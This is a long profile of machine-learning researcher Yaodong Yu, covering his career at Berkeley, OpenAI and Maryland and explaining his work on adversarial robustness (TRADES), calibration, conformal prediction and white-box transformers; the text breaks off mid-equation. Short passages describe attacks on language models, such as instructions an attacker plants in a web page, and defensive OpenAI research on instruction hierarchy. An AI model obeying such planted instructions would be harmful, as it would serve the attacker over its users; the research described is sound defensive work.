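# Yaodong Yu: career and research, from Berkeley to OpenAI and the University of Maryland

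## Who is Yaodong Yu, and where has he studied and worked?

Yaodong Yu is a machine-learning researcher who studies how reliably neural networks behave, especially when someone tries to make them fail or when their input differs from their training data. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2024. The University of Maryland lists him as an assistant professor of computer science, and he is also an author on research papers from OpenAI.

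Readers interested in AI safety will most likely know him from one of those OpenAI papers, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), on which he is sixth of eleven authors. The paper tested whether language models become harder to trick when they reason for longer, and found that they often do. Specialists may instead know him from a 2019 paper on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, or from the "white-box" networks he built with his doctoral adviser, Yi Ma.

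### Terms used throughout

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. The classic case is a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice that make an image classifier name the wrong object. For a language model, it may be a reworded request for forbidden help, or an instruction an attacker planted in a web page the model will read. *Adversarial robustness* is how well a model keeps behaving correctly on adversarial examples. Researchers often report the opposite measure, the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants.

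*Adversarial training* means training a model on the worst altered inputs found within a set of allowed changes. Ordinary training looks for the model $f$ that minimises the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ (a penalty for wrong answers) over inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big]$$

Adversarial training puts a second search inside the first:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}(f(t(x)),y)\Big]$$

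Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of changes to the input that don't alter the correct answer. For each input, the inner step looks for the change $t$ that hurts the model most, and the outer step then adjusts the model to do better on the altered input. Problems that combine minimization and maximization in this way are called min-max problems, and much of Yu's early work involves them. The method requires a lot of computation. Zaremba and colleagues stress a deeper weakness, which is that attackers can use changes outside the set $\mathcal{T}$ that the developer chose beforehand.

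*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs has to work at night. *Building Reliable AI under Distribution Shifts*, a Maryland dissertation, links such shifts to lower accuracy, fairness, robustness and safety. Shifts can occur without anyone intending harm, but an attack can be thought of as a shift that an opponent chooses, which is one reason the same people tend to work on both.

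To perform a task, a network first turns its input into a list of numbers called a *representation*. A good representation puts similar inputs close together and keeps different ones apart, so that a fairly simple rule can complete the task.

*Inference-time compute* is the computation a model uses to reason while it answers, after training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through intermediate steps before they reply, and a developer can let them take more or fewer steps without retraining them.

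### Education and early research

Yu earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Nanjing University in China, then a master's in computer science from the University of Virginia. He listed dates for his research jobs, but not for his degrees, on a homepage he last updated as a student. The first five rows below come from that page.

| Date | Place | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Sep 2016 – Aug 2017 | Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | Research assistant |
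| May – Dec 2018 | Petuum, Pittsburgh | Research intern |
| May – Aug 2021 | Google Research (remote) | Research intern |
| May – Oct 2022 | Meta AI, San Francisco | Research intern |
| From Oct 2022 | FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory | Visiting researcher |
| 2024 | University of California, Berkeley | Doctorate |
| By Jan 2025 | OpenAI | Co-author of research papers |
| Summer 2025 (planned) | University of Maryland | Assistant professor |

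During his year in Singapore, Yu worked on problems related to both of his later subjects. He published a method with Sulin Liu and Sinno Jialin Pan for solving a type of min-max problem across several machines with limited communication between them (2017). He also worked with Pan, Bo An and others on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from (2018).

At Virginia he wrote several papers with Quanquan Gu, an optimisation theorist who taught there at the time and later moved to the University of California, Los Angeles. Yu then interned at Petuum, a machine-learning company co-founded by Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University. Xing and Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley are among Yu's co-authors on the 2019 robustness paper, which came out the month after the internship ended. By then, a team that included Yu had won first place in the 2018 Adversarial Vision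 Challenge, a contest in attacking and defending image classifiers.

Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist who did much to make probabilistic models a standard tool of machine learning, became one of Yu's two doctoral advisers in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. The other was Yi Ma, a computer vision researcher known for methods that find simple structure in complicated data such as images. Broadly, Yu worked on optimisation and statistical guarantees with Jordan and on representations and network design with Ma, and wrote several papers with both. At Meta, Yu also worked on training image models under a formal guarantee of privacy.

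Yaodong Yu's 2024 thesis is titled "Reliable Representation Learning: Theory and Practice", according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project. That same year, he received a Rising Star Award from the Conference on Parsimony and Learning (CPAL).

The dblp bibliography for *Yaodong Yu*, which ran to May 2024, includes one article that is almost certainly by a namesake. It is about scheduling jobs in a flow shop, a factory where every job passes through the machines in the same order. The subject is unrelated to the rest of the page, and none of the article's six other authors appears elsewhere on it. The remaining entries are twenty conference papers, two journal articles and a number of preprints. Yu is first author on eight of the twenty conference papers and sole author of none, so results credited to him are nearly always a team's work. Ma is a co-author on eight of the twenty, Jordan on seven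 and Gu on three.

### The move to OpenAI

No public record gives the month Yu joined OpenAI or his job title there. Indirect evidence indicates that he joined in January 2025 or earlier.

The January 2025 paper is the earliest sign that Yu worked at OpenAI. Its experiments use o1-preview and o1-mini, early versions of o1, which OpenAI first released in September 2024. Yu is not on OpenAI's long list of credits for o1, which covers reasoning research, safety research, red teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) and management.

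Yu's absence from the o1 credits is only weak evidence that he joined OpenAI after o1 was finished. The January paper has eleven authors, and the credits name nine of them. The other two are Yu and Evgenia Nitishinskaya, who is one of the paper's three equal lead authors. OpenAI also thanked staff whom it had not listed by name. A study with this many experiments probably took some months, so a reasonable guess is that Yu joined in the second half of 2024.

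The latest evidence of Yu's connection with OpenAI is a March 2026 paper, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). It describes training tasks that teach a model whose instructions to prioritize when they conflict, so that, for instance, a stranger's text in a web page can't override the developer's rules. Yu is eleventh of thirteen authors, and the only affiliation on the title page is OpenAI. The subject is similar to that of the January 2025 study, and Stephanie Lin, Sam Toyer and Kai Xiao co-wrote both. Yu's connection with the company was therefore probably more than a single project between his degree and his professorship. However, a paper can appear after one of its authors has left, and whether Yu still works at OpenAI is not publicly known.

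### The post at Maryland

The University of Maryland hired Yu before there was any public record of him at OpenAI. In 2024, *New Tenure-Track Faculty to Join Department of Computer Science*, an announcement from the university's Department of Computer Science, named him as one of eight new faculty members, with a starting date of summer 2025. The department described his field as trustworthy machine learning and listed white-box networks, private foundation models (large models for general use), collaborative learning and robustness under distribution shift, but did not mention OpenAI. New professors quite often delay their first term by a year, and a stay in industry would fit into that gap.

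It is unclear whether he started on time. In January 2026, the *Yaodong Yu* page on the website of the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS) listed him as an assistant professor of computer science with an affiliate appointment in UMIACS. The institute still listed him as affiliate faculty in June 2026. Neither page gives a start date, and a university may well list a new professor online before they start.

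Teaching records suggest that Yu had not begun to teach. The University of Maryland Department of Computer Science's *Professor/Instructor Nomination Form* for autumn 2025 and spring 2026, which lists the people students could nominate for teaching awards, includes all seven colleagues hired in the same round as Yu but not Yu himself. The department's course pages also show no course under his name from autumn 2025 to autumn 2026. This is weaker evidence because the pages are incomplete. Han Shao and Mohit Iyyer are both on the nomination form but have no courses listed for the 2025–26 academic year.

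A leave of absence, a late start or a first year without teaching would each explain the gap. His OpenAI affiliation in March 2026 makes a leave or a late start seem more likely. There is also no public record of doctoral students who have graduated under him, but that is expected at this stage under any of these explanations.

### What he has said about AI risk

Yu's only known first-person public statement on the dangers of advanced AI consists of answers to two set questions on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The page is undated, but its photograph's URL contains "2022/05", so the institute probably posted it around May 2022, when Yu was still a student at Berkeley and about half a year before ChatGPT came out.

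The first question in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Yaodong Yu* was why he cared about "AI existential safety", meaning the prevention of catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity. He answered that machines would probably overtake people at many kinds of intellectual work within a few decades, which made him want to find out how to avoid undesired outcomes and understand when powerful systems fail. He did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe or describe how one might happen.

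His answer to the second question, about relevant research, is more specific. Before anyone can build trustworthy systems, he argued, researchers have to understand when and why models do well or badly, and they still lack a basic account of this. He then named three topics on which he was working:

- a theory of out-of-distribution generalisation, that is, of how well a model copes with distribution shift;
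- min-max optimisation for robust machine learning;
- uncertainty quantification with formal guarantees, meaning ways for a model to report how unsure it is that provably hold under stated conditions.

He was already working on these problems at the time. dblp's list for 2022 includes a paper on predicting a model's error on shifted data, one on faster min-max methods for learning under uncertainty about the data, and one on keeping a model's stated confidence accurate across several sources of data. He was arguing that his existing research in ordinary machine learning was relevant to existential safety. That position is defensible, since a system nobody can predict is hard to make safe, but it assumes that lessons from the failures of image classifiers and other small models carry over to much more powerful systems.

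His interests seem to have changed little since. His 2026 UMIACS profile lists the same three, along with interpretable networks and privacy. He does not appear to have discussed his views on AI risk in more detail in any talk, interview or post.

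## What did he contribute to optimisation, robustness and uncertainty?

### Escaping saddle points

Yu's papers with Quanquan Gu are about how to train a model efficiently. Training can be pictured as walking downhill on a landscape where each position is one setting of the model's parameters and the height is the loss. In a *convex* problem, the landscape is a single bowl, and walking downhill leads to the bottom. Neural networks give *non-convex* landscapes with many valleys, and finding the deepest one is in general NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast solution. Researchers usually settle for a *local minimum*, the bottom of some valley, which works about as well in many deep learning problems.

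Even that can take a long time because of *saddle points*. The top of a mountain pass is an example. The ground there is level, but it climbs towards the peaks on two sides and drops towards the valleys on the other two. An algorithm that follows only the slope (the gradient) can stall there. To tell a pass from a valley floor, it also needs the curvature, which the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) describes. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the surface bends downward in some direction.

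Yu, Xu and Gu (2017), in *Third-order Smoothness Helps*, a paper they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, looked for a point $x$ that is nearly level and has almost no downward bend:

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_{\min}(\nabla^2 f(x)) \ge -\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

They improved the step that leaves a saddle point. Once the algorithm has found a direction in which the surface bends downward with strength $\epsilon_H$, it compares a point some way ahead with a point equally far behind and moves to the lower one. The safe step length depends on how fast the curvature might change along the way. Earlier methods relied only on a limit $L_2$ on that rate of change, which permits a step of order $\epsilon_H/L_2$ that lowers the loss by order $\epsilon_H^3/L_2^2$.

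The new assumption, third-order smoothness, is that the third derivative also changes at a rate of at most $L_3$. Averaging the function's values at the two candidate points cancels the slope and third-derivative terms, which have opposite signs there. The remaining error is fourth-order and much smaller, so the step can grow to order $\sqrt{\epsilon_H/L_3}$ and the drop to order $\epsilon_H^2/L_3$. With $\epsilon_H = 0.01$ and both limits equal to 1, and ignoring constant factors, the step grows from 0.01 to 0.1 and the drop from a millionth to a ten-thousandth.

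The algorithm needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-10/3}$ gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with $\epsilon^{-7/2}$ for the best earlier methods. That is roughly a third as many at $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a tenth as many at $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. The best method then known for finding a stationary point of any kind, including a saddle point, needed the same order of evaluations.

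This is a worst-case bound, not a measured speed-up. Many networks also contain units with a sharp kink (ReLUs), so their losses lack the smooth third derivative that the proof needs. In June 2018, Xu and Gu, working with Dongruo Zhou, used the same larger step in a new algorithm in *Finding Local Minima via Stochastic Nested Variance Reduction*, and took their earlier result with Yu as the baseline to improve on.

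In an earlier preprint, Yu, Difan Zou and Gu tried another way to reduce computation, using algorithms for which the computation needed depends on how many saddle points they encounter. The two remaining papers with Gu are about the non-convex problems of recovering a low-rank matrix and training a network with one hidden layer.

### TRADES and the price of robustness

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) studies how much ordinary accuracy a classifier loses when it learns to withstand attacks. Hongyang Zhang is first author, Yu second and Michael I. Jordan last. The paper's training method, TRADES, is based on splitting a classifier's error under attack into the error it already makes on unaltered inputs and the error added when an attack changes a correct answer.

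Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, and an attacker may move an input $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the one above.) The *natural error* $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The *robust error* $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the share of inputs for which it gets at least one permitted version wrong, including the unaltered one.

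An attack can succeed in two ways. The classifier may be wrong about $x$ already, in which case the attacker has nothing to do. Or it may be right about $x$ but wrong about some point within $\epsilon$, which means that $x$ lies close to the decision boundary, where the prediction switches. The share of inputs in this second group is the *boundary error* $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$. No input belongs to both groups, and every successful attack belongs to one of them, so the shares add up:

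$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The paper uses a toy example to show that the two terms can conflict, which the equation alone doesn't show. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into strips of width $\epsilon$ whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. The most accurate classifier labels every strip correctly, so it makes no natural errors. But every point is within $\epsilon$ of a strip with the other label, so an attacker can flip every prediction. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attacker can change its answer.

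| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The example is a little odd because moving a point into the next strip changes its correct label, whereas an imperceptible change to a photograph of a dog doesn't make it one of a cat. This difference matters for the later dispute about whether the trade-off is inevitable.

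TRADES trains a network $f$ on a sum of two terms:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(X),Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(X),f(X'))\Big]$$

The first term is an ordinary classification loss, which rewards correct answers. The second penalises the largest change in the network's output that any permitted alteration to the input can cause, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight $1/\lambda$ on the second term sets the balance between them. In the toy example, a weight near zero leads to the most accurate classifier, and a very large weight leads to the constant classifier.

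To find the worst alteration, the algorithm first nudges the image at random, because the penalty has zero gradient at the original image. It then takes several small steps that increase the penalty, pulling the image back inside the permitted range after each one. Standard adversarial training compares the network's output on the altered image with the correct label. The TRADES penalty instead compares that output with the network's output on the original image, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

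Zhang and colleagues justified the objective by proving that, when there are two labels, a closely related sum limits how far the robust error can exceed the best possible natural error. They also proved that no tighter limit of this kind holds for every distribution of data. They trained their network using approximations to this theory, so the evidence that TRADES works in practice is mostly experimental.

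The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robust figures in the table are for a 20-step attack with access to the network's parameters.

| Training method | Weight $1/\lambda$ | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | – | 87.30% | 47.04% |
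| TRADES | 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

At weight 1, TRADES was slightly better on both measures. At weight 6, its natural accuracy was a few points lower but its robust accuracy was nearly ten points higher, and a 1,000-step attack reduced robust accuracy only slightly, to 56.43%. On a smaller network, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered natural accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, natural accuracy hardly changed.

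The team's entry in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge at NeurIPS was also based on TRADES, and it came first out of about 2,000 submissions. The organisers ran the five best attack programs against each defended model on images from 200 classes, giving the attacks access only to the labels the model returned. They scored each model by how much an image had to be changed to fool it. The average change needed to fool the TRADES entry was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up. According to Zhang and colleagues, attacks they built with a TRADES model also won the targeted-attack track, in which the attacker has to make the model return a particular wrong label.

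### Image robustness since then

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a good deal since 2019. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four strong attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 93.6% natural accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy when images can be changed by about as much as in the TRADES experiments. In the 2019 equation, this corresponds to a natural error of 6.4% and a boundary error of 18.3%. Both are lower than the 15.1% and 28.3% for TRADES at weight 6, which were measured against a weaker attack. The model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack.

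Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary ones. Bunzel found that the most robust CIFAR-10 model was 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary one. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on the larger ImageNet collection and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind research, but papers from 2026 describe much the same situation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls a modest loss of accuracy "a common trade-off in adversarial training". *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a better balance between accuracy and robustness than nine related methods on CIFAR-100, where one well-known earlier method correctly classifies 54.1% of images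 when they are unaltered and 25.2% under attack.

### What adversarial training leaves open

The main objection to TRADES and its relatives is that they protect only against changes that the developer chose in advance. Yu and his OpenAI co-authors later raised the same objection to adversarial training. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can alter many pixels by far more than 0.031, although a person still sees the same object. Zhang and colleagues did not address rotations, shifts or deformations, but noted that their framework could extend to them. The choice of limit also matters for simple pixel changes, because a limit on the change to any single pixel rules out a large change to a few pixels, which a limit on the total change might allow. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard under three measures of the size of a change, and reported that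 this revealed worst-case failures that a single measure misses.

The objection is even stronger for language models, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two wordings of a request, let alone list every wording an attacker might try.

Researchers also disagree about whether making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that it must in a simple artificial setting, and argued that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from ordinary ones. The TRADES example is also artificial, and neither proof establishes that the same trade-off exists for photographs.

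In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, including TRADES's first author, Hongyang Zhang, measured how close images of different classes come to each other. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.22, about seven times the change usually allowed to an attacker. Apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, the other three datasets they tested also had wide gaps between classes.

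Wide gaps between classes make a perfect classifier possible in principle. If any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, the classifier can choose the class with the nearest member. An attacker who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the answer stays correct. In the toy example the strips touch, so $r$ is zero and this argument doesn't guarantee any protection.

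Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent. They found that robust networks, including those trained with TRADES, did much worse on new images than on their training images, and that dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap. But the perfect classifier in their proof requires knowledge of every possible member of each class, while a real one has to learn from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs problems in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfectly robust one exists, and argues that the robust one's existence doesn't mean it can be learned.

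Yang and colleagues seem to be right on the narrow point that nothing in these image datasets forces a choice between robustness and accuracy. In practice, almost nobody has avoided that trade-off. Bunzel matched 184 robust models with ordinary counterparts, and only two of the robust models were more accurate, each by about 0.4 points.

### Knowing when a model will fail

At Berkeley, Yu also worked on detecting failures that training hasn't prevented. One way is to make a model's stated confidence trustworthy. A model is *calibrated* if, among all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. Researchers usually measure the shortfall by sorting $n$ answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and confidence:

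$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

This is the *expected calibration error*. A common way to reduce it is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature lowers the model's confidence in its top answer without changing which answer that is. The developer picks the temperature that best fits labelled data held back from training.

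A single temperature can look fine on average and still be wrong almost everywhere. If a model is overconfident about scans from one hospital and underconfident about scans from another, the errors can cancel when someone pools the data. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, therefore let the temperature vary with the input. Their method needs labelled data from several sources, or domains, and has three steps:

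1. Find the best temperature for each domain separately.
2. Take the network's internal representation of every example and fit a linear regression that predicts the domain's temperature from it.
3. For a new input, predict a temperature from its representation and use that to set the confidence.

The third step doesn't require knowing which domain the input came from, so the method also works on new domains. The team tested it on corrupted photographs, microscope images of cells and pictures of landmarks, using ten combinations of dataset and network. The method had the lowest average error in all ten, on both familiar and new domains.

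The size of the gain varied a lot. For the widely used network ResNet-50, the average calibration error on unfamiliar cell images was 26.2% without any correction, 13.8% with a single temperature and 5.3% with the new method. On unfamiliar landmark pictures, the new method reduced the error only to 9.8%, compared with 10.8% for a single temperature. In some individual domains, the single temperature did slightly better. The supporting theory guarantees good calibration only if the new domain resembles a mixture of the old ones, so a hospital with very unusual patients could still get misleading confidence figures.

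Projection Norm estimates how often a model errs on a batch of new data without needing the correct answers. In *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm* (2022), Yu, Yang and colleagues, including Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, had the model label the batch, trained a fresh copy on those labels and measured how far the copy's parameters ended up from those of a reference model. A larger distance predicts more errors. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, this measure explained 97% of the variation in error, compared with 94% for the best rival method. It needs a batch of roughly 1,000 examples or more, so it can't flag a single bad answer.

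In *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), joint first authors Charles Lu and Yu, with colleagues, used federated conformal prediction to show how several hospitals can build a diagnostic model without pooling their patients' data. The model returns a set of possible diagnoses that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The guarantee is an average over a fixed mixture of the hospitals' patients, so it may fail for a particular group. In *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee*, Wen, Simeone and Xing (2026) set out to close this gap for groups specified in advance.

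## What did he build with Yi Ma and at Meta?

Calibration and Projection Norm help a developer judge how far to trust a finished network. With Yi Ma, Yu worked on the design of the network itself. Engineers found most successful architectures by trial and error, and researchers still disagree about what some standard layers do. Ma's group works in the other direction. It first states in a formula what a good representation is, then derives each layer as a step that improves the formula's value. The group calls the result a *white-box network*. (In security research, "white-box access" means that an attacker can see a model's parameters, which is a different idea.)

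### Coding rate and rate reduction

In *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020), Yu, Chan and colleagues objected to the usual practice of training a network only to predict the right label. A network can meet that goal even when the labels are random, and the goal doesn't determine how the network organises its representation. They wanted each class to occupy a space of few dimensions, different classes to point in unrelated directions, and each class to vary internally as much as those two conditions allow.

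To express this in one number, they used the *coding rate*, which is roughly the number of bits per example needed to store the representations to a given precision:

$$R(Z)=\frac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}ZZ^{\top}\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is a matrix whose $N$ columns each represent one example with $d$ numbers. $Z^{\top}$ is $Z$ with its rows and columns swapped, and $ZZ^{\top}$ measures how widely the examples spread in each direction. $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted storage error. The determinant, $\det$, acts as a measure of volume, so representations that fill more space have a higher rate.

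*Maximal coding rate reduction* means choosing representations that make the rate of all the data as large as possible compared with the rates of the separate classes:

$$\Delta R=R(Z)-\sum_j\frac{N_j}{N}R(Z_j)$$

$Z_j$ contains the $N_j$ examples of class $j$, and $N_j$ takes the place of $N$ inside $R(Z_j)$.

Suppose there are two classes with one example each, and each example is an arrow of length 1 in the plane. Let $\epsilon=1$. If the arrows are at right angles, $ZZ^{\top}=I$, the determinant is 4 and the rate is $\frac12\log 4\approx0.693$, using natural logarithms. For a single arrow pointing in any direction, the determinant is 3 and the rate is $\frac12\log 3\approx0.549$.

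| Angle between the arrows | Rate of all the data | Weighted sum of class rates | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.693 | 0.549 | 0.144 |
| 60° | 0.661 | 0.549 | 0.112 |
| 0° | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0 |

The formula rewards a difference in direction, not distance. Two arrows pointing in opposite directions are as far apart as they can be, but their reduction is also zero because they lie on one line. Longer arrows would raise the reduction without separating the classes any better, so the method fixes the scale of the representations. In classification tests, representations learned this way were much less affected by wrong training labels than those learned with the usual loss.

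### From ReduNet to CRATE

An optimisation algorithm would increase the rate reduction in many small steps. *Unrolling* makes each step one layer of a network. ReduNet, which Kwan Ho Ryan Chan, Yu and others published in 2022, unrolled rate reduction directly, but each step needs the inverse of a large matrix, and the approach scaled poorly.

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, applied unrolling to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models and many image models. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and turns each into a *token*, a list of numbers. Its layers alternate between attention, where each token takes in information from others, and a small network that processes every token separately. The new network, CRATE, has layers of a similar shape, derived from this objective, which the group wants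 to be as large as possible:

$$R(Z)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(U_k^{\top}Z)-\lambda\|Z\|_0$$

The columns of $Z$ are now the tokens of one image. The network learns $K$ low-dimensional subspaces, which replace the labelled classes. $U_k^{\top}Z$ is the projection of the tokens onto the $k$-th subspace. The last term counts the non-zero numbers in $Z$, with weight $\lambda$, so the objective favours *sparse* tokens, which are mostly zeros.

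Each CRATE layer has two steps:

1. **Compress.** For each subspace, the layer projects all the tokens onto it, measures how similar the projections are and averages each one with those most like it. It then adds the result to the original tokens. This is an approximate step towards a smaller second term.
2. **Sparsify.** The layer re-expresses the tokens using a learned dictionary of patterns $D$, subtracts a small threshold from every number and replaces negative results with zero.

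In symbols, leaving out a constant in the first step:

$$Z'=Z+\sum_k U_kU_k^{\top}Z\;\text{softmax}\big((U_k^{\top}Z)^{\top}U_k^{\top}Z\big)$$

$$Z_{\text{next}}=\text{ReLU}\big(Z'+\eta D^{\top}(Z'-DZ')-\eta\lambda\mathbf{1}\big)$$

Softmax turns similarities into weights that add up to 1, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $\eta$ is a step size. The first line is almost standard attention, except that one matrix $U_k$ replaces the separate query, key and value matrices. The derivation fixes only the form of the layers. Their subspaces and dictionaries come from ordinary training on labelled images, which doesn't use the objective.

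Yu, Buchanan and colleagues compared CRATE with standard vision transformers on ImageNet:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% |

At about 22 million parameters, CRATE was only 1.6 points behind the standard model. But it improved little as it grew, and CRATE-Large was slightly less accurate than a standard model with less than a tenth of its parameters. The standard models could also have done better. *Token Statistics Transformer* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists a score of 79.8% for a ViT-Small of the same size, presumably the result of a better training recipe. The CRATE team chose the simplest version of every component and was not trying to set a record.

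### Larger and cheaper versions

Yu and Cihang Xie of the University of California, Santa Cruz, jointly supervised an attempt to scale up CRATE. In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) suspected that the sparsifying step limited scaling, because the matching part of a standard transformer has eight times as many parameters. They made the dictionary four times as large, used a separate dictionary to turn the sparse code back into tokens, and added the result to the old tokens instead of replacing them. These changes added 5.3, 2.0 and 0.7 points respectively to a Base model's ImageNet accuracy, raising it from 68.5% to 76.5%. Both versions were first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled collection.

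With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the new Base model reached a respectable 81.2%, against 84.0% for a standard ViT-Base. Smaller patches, which give the network more tokens per image, raised the Base model to 83.2% and the Large one to 85.1%. But all three changes made the block more like the standard one, which also has two separate matrices, a fourfold expansion and an addition at the end. Some of the gain therefore came from moving back towards the design that CRATE was supposed to explain.

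The *Token Statistics Transformer*, or ToST, has a more unusual design. Yu is seventh of nine authors on the paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Standard attention compares every token with every other, as CRATE does, so twice as many tokens means four times as many comparisons. Wu and colleagues avoided the comparisons by replacing the compression term with an upper bound. For a matrix $M$ that describes the spread of the tokens, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and any rotation $Q$,

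$$\sum_i f(\lambda_i)\le\sum_i f\big((Q^{\top}MQ)_{ii}\big),\qquad f(x)=\log(1+cx)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The two sides are equal when $Q$ lines up with the main directions of the spread. The right-hand side needs only the average squared size of the tokens along each direction. A ToST layer computes those averages, largely preserves the strong directions and shrinks the weak ones, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

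On ImageNet, a ToST model with 22.6 million parameters reached 77.9% accuracy, about two points below ViT-Small's 79.8%. ToST fell further behind on language. With texts of about 8,000 tokens, it needed 46% of the time and 24% of the memory of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at a similar size, but its prediction loss on web text was 3.20, compared with 2.84 for GPT-2 (lower is better). A larger ToST model, with 304 million parameters, reached 2.88. The team reused GPT-2's training settings without tuning them, so some of this gap may be avoidable.

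### How interpretable are these networks?

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues called CRATE "fully mathematically interpretable". A longer paper, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?* (2023), claims that each layer does the job it was derived to do and, separately, that people can interpret the network's internal representations more easily than a standard transformer's.

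The main evidence for readable representations comes from segmentation, the task of outlining the objects in an image. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) reports that outlines appear inside CRATE even though it was trained only on image labels. Yang, Li and colleagues later scored such outlines against human-drawn ones, using average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. CRATE scored 1.0 and a standard transformer 0.4. The scaled-up Large model reached 1.4, but all of these scores are very low. The 2023 paper left it to future work to match DINO, a method that learns without labels and is known for good outlines. An outline also shows where the network found an object, but not why it assigned the image a label.

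To test the first claim, the CRATE team measured compression and sparsity at every layer, averaged over 1,000 images. Both improved in most layers, and they improved more in trained networks than in untrained ones.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a flaw in the derivation. (All three are at the University of Hong Kong, where Ma also has an affiliation, and Difan Zou co-wrote a 2017 preprint with Yu, so this is not a wholly independent test.) The compression term is a sum of logarithms of numbers $\lambda\ge1$, and near 1 each logarithm is approximately

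$$\log\lambda\approx(\lambda-1)-\tfrac12(\lambda-1)^2$$

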